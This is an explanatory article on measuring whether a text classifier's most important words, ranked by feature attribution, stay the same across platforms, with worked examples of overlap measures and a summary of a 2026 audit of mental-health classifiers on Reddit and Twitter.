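# Do a text classifier's most important words stay the same across platforms?

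## How a classifier's important words are ranked and compared

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, or posts that suggest anxiety and posts that do not. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rules they follow. To find out which words influence a prediction, researchers use feature attribution methods, which score each token (a unit of text as the model reads it) by how much it mattered to the output. Combining the scores from many texts produces a ranked list of words for each class.

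These lists can help when someone trains a classifier on posts from one platform, the source, and applies it to another, the target. Reddit and Twitter differ in their users, post lengths and vocabulary, but if a class means the same thing on both, some of the evidence for it should be the same. For example, a person describing a panic attack will probably write *panic* on either site. A classifier that has learned something about anxiety should therefore rely on some of the same words on both platforms. If its important words change completely, it may have learned the habits of one platform instead. Pall and Yadav (2026) raise this concern in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* about classifiers that look for signs of depression, anxiety and stress in social media posts. The argument supports only partial overlap between the lists, and it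 doesn't establish how much overlap to expect.

### From one post to a list of words

Consider how a classifier might sort an invented post, *so anxious tonight, overthinking everything*, into one of the four classes that Pall and Yadav use: normal, depression, anxiety and stress. The model's tokenizer first splits the post into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while a rarer one such as *overthinking* might become *over*, *think* and *ing*. The network turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, passes the embeddings through its layers and outputs a probability for each class. If anxiety gets 0.90 and the other three classes share the rest, the classifier predicts anxiety.

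An attribution method gives each token a score for a given class. It might give 0.42 to *anxious*, then split *overthinking* into *over* (0.10), *think* (0.21) and *ing* (0.04), with small scores for all other tokens. Ranking whole words requires combining the scores of their pieces, and the rule for doing so affects the ranking. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, gave each word the highest score among its pieces. Under that rule, *overthinking* gets 0.21, half the score of *anxious*. Adding the scores would give it 0.35, much closer to *anxious*.

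The next step combines the scores for all occurrences of a word into one score. Pall and Yadav did this over 200 texts from each platform. Summing the scores can produce a very different ranking from averaging them. Suppose *my* occurs 150 times with an average score of 0.05, and *panicking* occurs three times with an average score of 0.50. *Panicking* ranks higher by average, but *my* ranks higher by sum (7.5 against 1.5). *TopEx* (2023), a method for comparing models, makes this choice a setting. It adds up a word's absolute scores and multiplies the total by either one, which keeps the sum, or the inverse of the word's count, which gives the average.

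Other schemes start from counts. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) defines aggregation as any function that maps a word and a class to a number. Its variants are based on how often a word "anchors" a prediction, meaning that the prediction very probably stays the same if the rest of the text changes but that word remains. One variant takes the square root of this count. Another divides the count by the word's total occurrences, which worked best for classifiers with two classes.

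When words are ranked by their average score, a word that occurs once with an extremely high score ranks at the top. Rönnqvist and colleagues guarded against this when they built keyword lists for eight kinds of web text, such as how-to pages and discussion forums. They used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, kept the 20 highest-scoring words of each text and dropped any word found in five documents or fewer. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times, splitting the data afresh and retraining the classifier each time, and kept only words selected in more than 60% of the runs. They reasoned that a word selected inconsistently across runs probably reflects an unrepresentative split or chance variation in training.

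The top words for discussion forums were *question*, *faq*, *forum* and *answer*, roughly as one would hope. The list for narrative texts began with *newswire*, *reddit* and *afp* (a news agency). These three words appeared in all 100 runs, yet they seem to indicate where a text came from more than whether it tells a story. A word can therefore remain important each time the classifier is retrained on one corpus and still be unlikely to remain important on another platform.

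The top-K set is the K highest-ranked words in the finished list. Pall and Yadav used values of K from 5 to 20. Repeating the same steps on posts from the second platform gives a second set.

### How the methods assign scores

Any method that scores each token fits this procedure, but the scores measure different things. Signed scores show whether a word pushes the output towards the class or away from it, while unsigned scores show only the size of its influence.

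Gradient saliency measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in a token's embedding. Pall and Yadav compute it as

$$s_i = \left\| \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial E_i} \right\|_2$$

where $E_i$ is the embedding of token *i*, $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of class *y* for text *x*, and the double bars stand for the length of the gradient vector. A length is never negative, so the score has no sign, and *anxious* and *relaxed* could both sit near the top of a list for anxiety. The method has decent credentials all the same. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) adopted it for BERT, a widely used language model, because earlier tests had found it the most faithful method for exposing shortcuts, words that predict the label in one dataset without bearing on what the label means.

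Taking the gradient of the probability gives more weight in class-level lists to posts the model is unsure about. In a two-class model with a logistic output, this gradient equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the raw score. That factor is about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure and 0.24 when it is 60% sure. Other things being equal, a post classified with 60% confidence therefore contributes roughly 24 times as much to the list as one classified with 99% confidence.

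Integrated gradients is a response to this kind of flattening. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is plainly responsible for the output. Their method starts from a baseline $x'$ that carries no signal (for text, usually embeddings of all zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input $x$ and accumulates the gradient on the way:

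$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy case, with a baseline of 0, this correctly gives the input a score of 1. Scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the input and its output for the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral well enough.

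SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, with tokens as the players. A token's score is the average change in the model's output when that token is added, taken over every possible order of adding the tokens. Suppose a model gives anxiety a probability of 0.2 for an empty text, 0.2 for *not*, 0.9 for *anxious* and 0.4 for *not anxious*. Adding *not* to the empty text changes nothing, while adding it to *anxious* lowers the output by 0.5, so its score is the average, −0.25. By the same arithmetic, *anxious* gets +0.45. The two scores sum to 0.2, the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty one. A text of 30 tokens has over a billion subsets, so software estimates the scores from a sample of them, and two runs on the same text can give different scores.

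LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also works by altering the input. It deletes words from a text to make many variants, weights each variant by its closeness to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs (Zia and Malik, 2026, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*). Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model, which has both a direction and a size.

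Leave-one-out deletion, the simplest of these methods, removes one word, runs the classifier again and subtracts the new output from the original. For *not anxious*, removing *not* raises the output from 0.4 to 0.9, a score of −0.5, and removing *anxious* lowers it to 0.2, a score of +0.2. The signs match SHAP's, but *not* now has the larger score by size instead of *anxious*, so the most important word can depend on the method even when the model and text are the same. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested a similar method called occlusion, which replaces the word with a neutral stand-in instead of deleting it.

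Attention scores come from inside the network. A transformer, the architecture behind BERT, updates its representation of each token by mixing in information from the others, and attention weights set how much comes from each. The weights are never negative. *GlobEnc* (2022) combines them with the other parts of each layer and tracks how much every word contributes to a marker token at the start of the text. For the review "big fat waste of time" it picks out *waste*. Attention weights by themselves cover only one of the routes by which a token can affect the output, an objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised about an older type of network.

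Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent, and that a ranking is meaningful only relative to them. A comparison across platforms has to use the same method on each, or it will mix differences due to the method with differences between the platforms.

### Comparing two lists

The usual measure of agreement between two top-K sets is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

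$$J_K(A,B) = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_K(A) \cap \mathrm{top}_K(B)|}{|\mathrm{top}_K(A) \cup \mathrm{top}_K(B)|}$$

It ranges from 0, when the sets share no words, to 1, when they are identical, and ignores the order of the words. Here are two invented lists for anxiety with K = 5.

| Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|
| anxious | panic |
| panic | exam |
| therapist | anxious |
| symptoms | tonight |
| medication | ugh |

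The two lists share *anxious* and *panic* and contain eight distinct words in total, so the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25, even though 40% of the words in each list appear in the other. Whether 0.25 is low depends on how much overlap would be expected by chance and on the choice of measure.

Researchers compute this score for three different comparisons, whose results are easy to confuse. Pall and Yadav trained all their models on a single corpus, then took one trained version of each and explained its predictions on texts from several platforms. The model's weights stay fixed and only the texts change, so a low overlap means that the same classifier responds most strongly to different words on different platforms. Whether important words persist across platforms is mainly a question about this comparison.

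One could instead train a separate classifier on each platform and compare their lists. The weights would then differ along with the texts, so a low overlap could mean that different words indicate the class on each platform. The comparison would provide little information about how either classifier behaves on a platform it wasn't trained on.

Another approach is to explain a single text twice. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) does this with two copies of a classifier that differ only in their random starting values, and also by running SHAP repeatedly on one model. Neither comparison involves a change of platform, so the results give a baseline for how much rankings vary without one. They are not directly comparable with the other results, however, because the paper compares the top share of a text's own tokens, for example the top 25%. Both sets therefore come from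 the same small pool of words, and chance alone will produce a good deal of agreement, whereas lists from two platforms draw on two large vocabularies that only partly overlap.

### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution stability is the degree to which rankings stay the same when a named condition changes, such as the platform, the training seed or the explanation method. Naming the condition matters because the term is used in different ways. Atanasova and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that reserves "stability" for similar texts under one model and uses "consistency" for different models that make the same prediction.

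Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two separate. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would tell them when to trust the output, but the highlights would not reflect how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. Researchers more often test it by deleting the top-ranked words and measuring the effect on the prediction.

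The opposite case occurs in real models. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict what kind of answer a question calls for, and integrated gradients marked *charles* as a trigger for yes-or-no questions. This looks like nonsense to a reader, but it may accurately describe a network that had learned a coincidence in its training questions. Atanasova and colleagues found a similar split between architectures. Explanations of a transformer agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked, while a simpler convolutional network had the highest faithfulness scores for seven of the nine techniques.

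Stability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. One test that Zafar and colleagues use compares a trained classifier with a copy that has random weights in every layer except the encoder, the part that turns text into numbers. If both versions yield the same top words for a text, the explanation is very stable but unlikely to be faithful, because the random weights have wiped out most of what the classifier had learned about its classes. Conversely, an unstable list may be faithful. A classifier might respond to *therapist* on Reddit and to *ugh* on Twitter, and an accurate attribution method would then have to return two different lists.

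## What the overlap score can and cannot register

The overlap of 0.25 between the two invented lists is hard to judge without knowing which values the score can take and how many words could have appeared on both lists.

### The values it can take

If two top-K sets share *m* words, each has K − *m* words of its own, so together they contain 2K − *m* distinct words. The overlap is therefore

$$J = \frac{m}{2K-m}$$

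and only K + 1 values are possible.

| Shared words | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| 6 | – | 0.429 | 0.176 |
| 7 | – | 0.538 | 0.212 |
| 8 | – | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| 9 | – | 0.818 | 0.290 |
| 10 | – | 1 | 0.333 |

With K = 10, replacing the last word in one list can move the score from 0.176 to 0.25. A difference of that size between two pairs of platforms may therefore depend on which of two nearly equal words ranked tenth. Each additional shared word also raises the score by more than the one before. The first adds 0.053 and the tenth adds 0.182, so lists that share half their words score 0.33 rather than 0.5.

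The uneven steps distort averages. Suppose a study with K = 10 averages the overlap for two classes. If the lists are identical for one class and share no words for the other, the average is 0.5. If they share five words in each class, the average is 0.33, although the total number of shared words is ten in both cases. Readers need the individual scores to convert an average such as 0.08 back into a number of shared words.

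Scores for different values of K are not directly comparable. One shared word gives 0.111 at K = 5 and 0.026 at K = 20, the smallest and largest values Pall and Yadav used. A fall from the first score to the second means that the fifteen words added to each list produced no new match, not that agreement broke down further along the lists.

### The overlap that chance would produce

Suppose each list is a random draw of K words from a common pool of V words. Each word has probability K/V of being in one list and K²/V² of being in both. Summing over all V words gives an average of K²/V shared words. For K = 10, the results are as follows.

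| Words in the pool | Average number shared | Probability of sharing at least one | Average Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,265 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.011 |

The largest pool is the full vocabulary of the tokenizer for RoBERTa, a widely used relative of BERT. A single shared word is about 500 times the number expected by chance with that pool, but only five times with a pool of 500 words. With the smaller pool, random lists would share at least one word in nearly a fifth of comparisons.

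The smaller pools are more realistic because a word that doesn't occur in the sample has no attribution score and so cannot enter the list. A few hundred posts contain only a small part of RoBERTa's vocabulary, and many entries in that vocabulary are fragments of words. Treating every entry as a candidate makes almost any overlap look impressive, so the pool size is worth checking whenever a study compares its overlaps with a random baseline, as Pall and Yadav do.

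In practice, each platform has its own pool of words. If the Reddit sample contains V<sub>A</sub> distinct words, the Twitter sample contains V<sub>B</sub>, and W words occur in both, only those W words can match. Two lists of K words would then share an average of K²W/(V<sub>A</sub>V<sub>B</sub>) words by chance. With 1,000 words on Reddit, 500 on Twitter and 300 in both, ten-word lists would share 0.06 words on average.

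Even this calculation assumes that every word is equally likely to reach the list, which is far from true if the ranking favours common words. If all ten words always came from the same 50 very common words, random lists would share two words on average, an overlap of 0.111. A better baseline would shuffle the attribution scores among the tokens of each text, rebuild both lists by the original procedure and repeat this many times. The shuffled lists keep the real word frequencies and vocabularies, so any overlap beyond theirs has to come from how the model distributes its scores among the tokens.

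### Correcting the score for chance

Researchers working on feature selection, the choice of which input variables a model should use, ran into the same problem when they compared the variables chosen in repeated runs. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed that a measure of agreement should rise with the number of shared items, have fixed limits and give the same value for any two random sets. Her index takes the number of shared items beyond chance and divides it by the largest excess possible:

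$$I = \frac{m - K^2/V}{K - K^2/V}$$

On Kuncheva's index, identical sets score 1, random sets score about 0, and sets that share fewer items than expected by chance score below 0. In her worked example, two rankings of ten variables share two of their top three, which gives an index of 0.52 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.5. As the selected sets grow to include nearly all ten variables, the Jaccard overlap rises towards 1 whatever the rankings. When Kuncheva compared ten random rankings, her index stayed near 0 for every set size, while the Jaccard overlap climbed.

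Applied to the K = 10 column above, the index gives these values for pools of 500 and 50 words.

| Shared words | Jaccard overlap | Index, V = 500 | Index, V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.020 | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.082 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.184 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.490 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a pool of 500 words, chance matters little, and the index is close to the uncorrected share of each list that also appears in the other. Two shared words score zero if the pool has only 50 words, because that much overlap is expected by chance. The correction therefore depends on the choice of V, and a bad choice can do more harm than leaving the correction out.

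Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018, *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*) checked 15 existing measures against five desirable properties, including a correction for chance, and found that none had all five. Kuncheva's index does not because it requires both sets to be the same size. Top-K lists usually meet that requirement, although a class with only a few short posts might not have K eligible words.

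For two sets of equal size, Pearson's correlation coefficient, an older statistic, is the same as Kuncheva's index. Nogueira and Brown (2016) found in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection* that Pearson's coefficient has all the properties they wanted. If each top-K set is written as a row of V digits, with a 1 for every word in the set and a 0 for every other word, the covariance of the two rows is *m*/V − K²/V², and the variance of each is K/V − K²/V². Dividing the covariance by the variance and multiplying top and bottom by V gives exactly Kuncheva's index.

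Nogueira and colleagues also stress that any stability score is an estimate with a margin of error. Their method provides confidence intervals but needs many lists from repeated samples of the data. A comparison with only one list per platform gives a single score, with no indication of how much it would change with another 200 posts. They repeat a warning that having so many measures available may lead researchers to choose whichever one makes their method look most stable.

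### Words missing from one of the samples

If no tweet in the sample contains *therapist*, the word cannot appear on the Twitter list, however strongly it would affect the classifier's output. When only *c* of the K words on the Reddit list occur anywhere in the Twitter sample, the lists can share at most *c* words, so the overlap cannot exceed *c*/(2K − *c*). If both *therapist* and *medication* were missing from the tweets in the invented example, at most three of the five words could match, and the overlap could not exceed 3/7, or 0.43. Words on the Twitter list that are missing from the Reddit sample limit the overlap in the same way, and the lower of the two limits applies.

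A word can be absent from one sample even when people use it equally often on both platforms. Suppose *therapist* accounts for one word in every 5,000 on each. A sample of 200 Reddit posts with 200 words each has 40,000 words, and *therapist* should occur about eight times. A sample of 200 tweets with 20 words each has only 4,000, and the probability that the word never occurs is about 45%. Two samples with the same number of texts can therefore produce a low ceiling on the overlap score because tweets are short. Matching the number of words instead of the number of texts would remove this difference.

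Another option is to rank only words that occur a minimum number of times in both samples, or to divide the overlap by its ceiling. Kuncheva's index allows this division because the maximum in its denominator need not be K. In the example, two shared words out of a possible three would score about 0.67 if chance overlap is negligible. But both methods measure only whether the classifier responds alike to words that both samples contain. If people on Twitter mention therapists less often, the missing word reflects a real difference between the platforms, which someone planning to use the classifier on Twitter needs to know about. It therefore makes sense to report the overlap both with and without such words.

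### How averaging and summing shape the lists

The earlier example of *my* and *panicking* showed that averaging ranks rare words higher, while summing ranks common words higher. In a comparison across platforms, one of these effects raises the overlap and the other lowers it.

When words are ranked by average score, rare words can fill the top ten by chance. Suppose a classifier treats all words alike, so that each has a long-run average score of 0.05, and scores for single occurrences vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average over *n* occurrences has a standard deviation of 0.10/√*n*. For a word that occurs 100 times, this is 0.01, so its average will almost certainly lie between 0.02 and 0.08. For a word that occurs once, it is 0.10. If the sample has 500 words that occur once and their scores follow a normal distribution, about eleven will exceed 0.25 by chance.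 These words will fill the top ten, and they are also the least likely to appear in the second sample, so the overlap will be close to zero even though the classifier behaves identically on both platforms.

Summing the scores instead gives about 5 to a word that occurs 100 times, while few words that occur once get more than 0.3. The lists fill up with words such as *i*, *my* and *and*, which any two samples of English posts share. The overlap can then be high without any evidence that the classifier has learned what anxiety means.

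A minimum count, like the one Rönnqvist and colleagues used, helps when word scores are averaged. When they are summed, building lists for the other classes as well is a useful check. If *my* ranks near the top for anxiety, depression and normal posts alike, its presence on both platforms' anxiety lists shows little agreement between them. An overlap score is hard to interpret if its aggregation rule is unknown.

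### Taking order and synonyms into account

The Jaccard overlap ignores the order of the words, but several other measures use it. The invented lists for Reddit (*anxious, panic, therapist, symptoms, medication*) and Twitter (*panic, exam, anxious, tonight, ugh*) show how the measures differ.

Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of words are in opposite orders on the two lists. Only *anxious* and *panic* appear on both lists, and their order differs, so tau for that pair is −1, its lowest value. Including the six words that appear on only one list requires an extra rule.

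Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moves. *Anxious* moves two places and *panic* moves one. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, suggest a penalty of half the list's length for each missing word, or 2.5 for a list of five. Three words are missing, which adds 7.5 and brings the total to 10.5. They set the maximum for a list of five at 12, so the similarity is 1 − 10.5/12, or 0.13.

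Rank-biased overlap compares the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on. In the example, the shared proportions are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 2/4 and 2/5. The score is a weighted average of these proportions:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = p^K\frac{m_K}{K} + (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{K}p^{\,d-1}\frac{m_d}{d}$$

where $m_d$ is the number of words shared by the top *d* of each list, and *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. Small values of *p* put most of the weight on the top few words. The example scores 0.26 with *p* = 0.5 and 0.40 with *p* = 0.9. The choice of measure alone therefore moves the similarity between 0.13 and 0.40.

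Burger and colleagues found a much wider range in a real explanation. They used LIME to explain how a classifier classified a patient's description of heartburn, then changed *lot* to *lots* and *vomit* to *puked* and explained the new version. Across nine measures, the similarity of the two explanations ranged from 0.10 (their version of Kendall's tau) to 0.90 (a weighted Jaccard overlap). The plain Jaccard overlap was 0.72. The weighted version counts each word in proportion to its score in the original explanation, and *heartburn*, which stayed in first place, had by far the largest score.

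Their main experiment tested how such differences affect conclusions about stability. An automated search replaced words in a text with close alternatives, trying to push the similarity between the old and new explanations below a threshold without changing the predicted class. The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT, trained on two datasets, one of tweets (about 11 words each) and one of symptom descriptions (about 29). They generated 50 altered texts for each combination of measure, threshold and dataset.

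At a threshold of 50%, the search succeeded for 88% of the tweets and 98% of the symptom descriptions with the Jaccard overlap, but for none of the tweets and 2% of the symptom descriptions with the weighted Jaccard overlap. LIME's explanations therefore look very easy to disrupt under one measure and nearly impossible to disrupt under the other. The threshold mattered about as much. For tweets, the Jaccard success rate rose from 2% at a threshold of 30% to 24% at 40%, 88% at 50% and 100% at 60%. Whether the overlap between platforms counts as "low" could depend on the chosen cut-off in a similar way.

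The results for Kendall's tau are somewhat suspect because the formula that Burger and colleagues print counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, not the pairs of words whose order has changed. If a new word enters at the top, every other word moves down one place, so every position counts as a difference even though the old words keep their order. This probably contributes to the success rates of 95% to 100% at every threshold, though Burger and colleagues attribute them to LIME's variation from run to run.

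All of these measures treat *vomit* and *puked* as completely different words. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) gave synonyms partial credit based on the similarity of their embeddings, then rescored the successful attacks. The table shows the success rates at the 50% threshold before and after this change.

| Measure | Tweets | Tweets, with synonyms | Symptoms | Symptoms, with synonyms |
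|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau (as printed) | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard overlap | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Most of the apparent instability under the Jaccard overlap therefore came from replacing one word with another of similar meaning. Similar substitutions could easily occur between platforms, with *medication* on the Reddit list and *meds* on the Twitter list. The classifier may be responding to the same evidence on both platforms, but the Jaccard overlap counts two unmatched words.

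The method would be harder to apply across platforms. In the experiment, the search made the substitutions itself, so the researchers knew which word had replaced which. Two platforms come with no such pairs, so someone would have to decide that *meds* corresponds to *medication* and that *ugh* has no particular counterpart. Embeddings are an imperfect guide for this because they often place opposites such as *anxious* and *relaxed* close together. The formula also adds the credit for synonyms to the number of shared words but still counts both synonyms among the distinct words, so two lists made up entirely of perfect synonyms would score 0.5 instead of 1. Merging obvious variants such as *medication* and *meds* before ranking would be simpler and would let two matching lists score 1.

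These experiments compare explanations of single texts, and the alterations were designed to change those explanations, so the percentages don't predict how much class-level lists from two platforms will overlap. But the experiments show that a claim of instability can depend heavily on the measure. A second measure should therefore accompany the first, preferably one that uses the scores or the order.

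### Small changes in score, different top words

A top-K set also leaves out how close the scores were. Suppose four words have these scores on two platforms.

| Word | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| panic | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| worried | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| nervous | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| scared | 0.048 | 0.051 |

The top two words on Reddit are the bottom two on Twitter, so the Jaccard overlap for K = 2 is zero. But no word's importance score differs by more than 0.003 between the two platforms, so comparing the scores directly would suggest near-perfect agreement.

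*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in repeated SHAP runs on the same model and input. The study's main datasets were tables of data about people, covering credit risk, income, loan default and diabetes, with 8 to 16 variables each. It used no text. SHAP has to fill in values for the variables it treats as absent, and the researchers drew these values from a fresh sample of 100 training examples in each of five runs.

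Each type of measure had a randomized baseline for judging whether two runs differed by much. For the size of the scores, the baseline was the typical distance between two explanations that each spread a fixed total at random across the variables, with a few variables receiving most of it. For rankings, the baseline came from the Mallows model, which generates noisy copies of a starting ranking. The more pairs a copy has in the wrong order, the less likely the model is to produce it. The threshold was the average distance between two copies at the lowest noise level considered.

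The K²/V calculation gives the overlap expected between two unrelated lists drawn at random from a pool, whereas the Mallows model gives the overlap expected between two noisy versions of the same list. The overlap between platforms can be well above the random level and still fall short of the Mallows level. However, the Mallows level is not an independent standard, because Hwang and colleagues chose the noise levels to resemble the variation they had observed.

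The explanations looked stable when compared by the size of their scores, with the share of comparisons above the baseline rounding to 0% for every dataset and model in the main results. They looked much less stable when compared by their top three variables. For one neural network, the FT-Transformer, the share above the baseline was 24% for income, 28% for credit risk, 30% for diabetes and 49% for loan default. Even the single most important variable differed in 43% of comparisons in the loan default data.

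The top-3 Jaccard overlap takes only four values, so a small change is enough to exceed the baseline. If two sets of three differ by one variable, their overlap drops from 1 to 0.5, and that drop already exceeds the threshold. The percentages therefore give the proportion of comparisons in which the top three were not identical. They also depend on K, the number of top variables compared. For the credit risk data and the same network, the proportion was 14% for the top two variables, 26% for the top three, 36% for the top four and 46% for the top five, averaged over four ways of drawing the examples.

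The dataset most like a text classifier's vocabulary was a set of heart recordings with 278 variables. SHAP gave non-zero scores to only ten variables in each explanation, so comparing those variables resembles comparing top-10 word lists. The average Jaccard overlap between runs was 0.34 to 0.36, roughly the score for two lists of ten that share five variables. Two random lists of ten would share only about 0.36 variables on average, so the agreement was far above chance. However, about half of each list changed between runs, even though the model and input stayed the same.

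When Hwang and colleagues replaced random samples with a summary of the training data made by a clustering method, repeated runs agreed much more closely. This didn't settle which list was right, though. In the loan default data, 78% to 90% of the explanations based on these summaries had a different top three from an explanation based on the full training data.

Gradient saliency, the method in Pall and Yadav's formula, involves no such sampling and gives the same scores every time for a fixed model and text. A class-level list still depends on which posts are in the sample, and a different 200 posts from the same platform will shift the combined scores a little. This can change the list if the words around tenth place are nearly tied. Publishing scores for the listed words and those just below the cut-off would let readers judge whether a missing word fell far down the ranking or only from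 tenth place to eleventh.

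## The 2026 audit of mental-health classifiers

In an August 2026 preprint, Pall and Yadav applied this kind of comparison to four transformers, which they trained on one corpus and then ran on Reddit comments and tweets. The comparison is one of five parts of what they call an audit, a set of checks to run before using a model on a new platform. Their classes are proxies because nobody diagnosed the people who wrote the posts.

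### The data and the models

Pall and Yadav trained on 35,556 texts from a mental-health corpus on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site, and kept another 7,620 for testing. Their Reddit comments came from the dataset in *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), for which human raters chose among 27 emotions and a neutral label. Their tweets came from a dataset with six emotion labels.

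Neither of these datasets has mental-health labels, so the audit converted their emotion labels into mental-health ones. On Reddit, sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment became depression; nervousness and fear became anxiety; and anger and annoyance became stress. On Twitter, sadness became depression, fear became anxiety and anger became stress. Every other emotion counted as normal.

| | Kaggle | Reddit | Twitter |
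|---|---|---|---|
| Test texts | 7,620 | 6,257 | 2,883 |
| Average length in words | 118.3 | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| Texts over 64 tokens | 59.2% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Original labels | mental health | emotion | emotion |
| Normal | about 29% | about 81% | 43.6% |
| Depression | 56.6% | 6.6% | 30.1% |
| Anxiety | 7.5% | about 12% with stress | 12.3% |
| Stress | 7.2% | (see above) | 14.0% |

The approximate figures are calculated. The figure for normal comments on Reddit comes from the F1 score (a measure that combines missed posts and false alarms) that Pall and Yadav report for a classifier that always predicts "normal".

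Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained on general English text. The other two had also been trained on emotion data. GoEmotions-RoBERTa had learned from the dataset that supplied the Reddit comments, so Pall and Yadav treat its Reddit results only as a reference point. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, confirms this overlap (*roberta base go emotions*). They count the fourth model, Emotion-DistilRoBERTa, as independent, although in their limitations they concede some overlap with the test data. Its Hugging Face model card lists GoEmotions and a 2018 emotion dataset that appears to be the source of the tweets. The Hugging Face entry for the tweets cites a 2018 paper whose first author, Elvis Saravia, has the same first name as the author on the card. Only BERT and RoBERTa are therefore strictly independent of both test sources.

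Pall and Yadav built the word lists by applying gradient saliency to 200 texts per source. Their full table of overlaps covers only the top 10 words.

The other four parts of the audit show that the models worked badly outside the Kaggle corpus. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a random post from a class a higher score for that class than a random post from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For the three models that Pall and Yadav call independent, the average AUC across classes fell from 0.983–0.987 on Kaggle to 0.637–0.685 on Reddit and 0.596–0.611 on Twitter. They describe this as a drop of 30–35% on Reddit and 38–40% on Twitter, but the models lost 62–72% of their advantage over guessing on Reddit and 77–80% on Twitter. All the differences between sources were statistically significant. The typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy grew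 from about 6 percentage points on Kaggle to about 20 on Reddit and 50 on Twitter. Rescaling the outputs removed most of this gap but did not make the models better at telling the classes apart. In the check on fairness between platforms, the share of depression posts that BERT and RoBERTa detected was 83 percentage points lower on Reddit than on Kaggle.

### How many words the lists share

The table below converts the overlaps at K = 10 into numbers of shared words.

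| Model | Class | Kaggle–Reddit | Kaggle–Twitter | Reddit–Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Normal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BERT | Depression | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BERT | Anxiety | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BERT | Stress | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| RoBERTa | Normal | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| RoBERTa | Depression | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RoBERTa | Anxiety | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| RoBERTa | Stress | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | Normal | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | Depression | 1 | 0 | 0 |
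| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | Anxiety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | Stress | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | Normal | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | Depression | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | Anxiety | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | Stress | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total, out of 160** | | **10** | **4** | **21** |
| **Pairs with no shared word** | | **8 of 16** | **14 of 16** | **2 of 16** |

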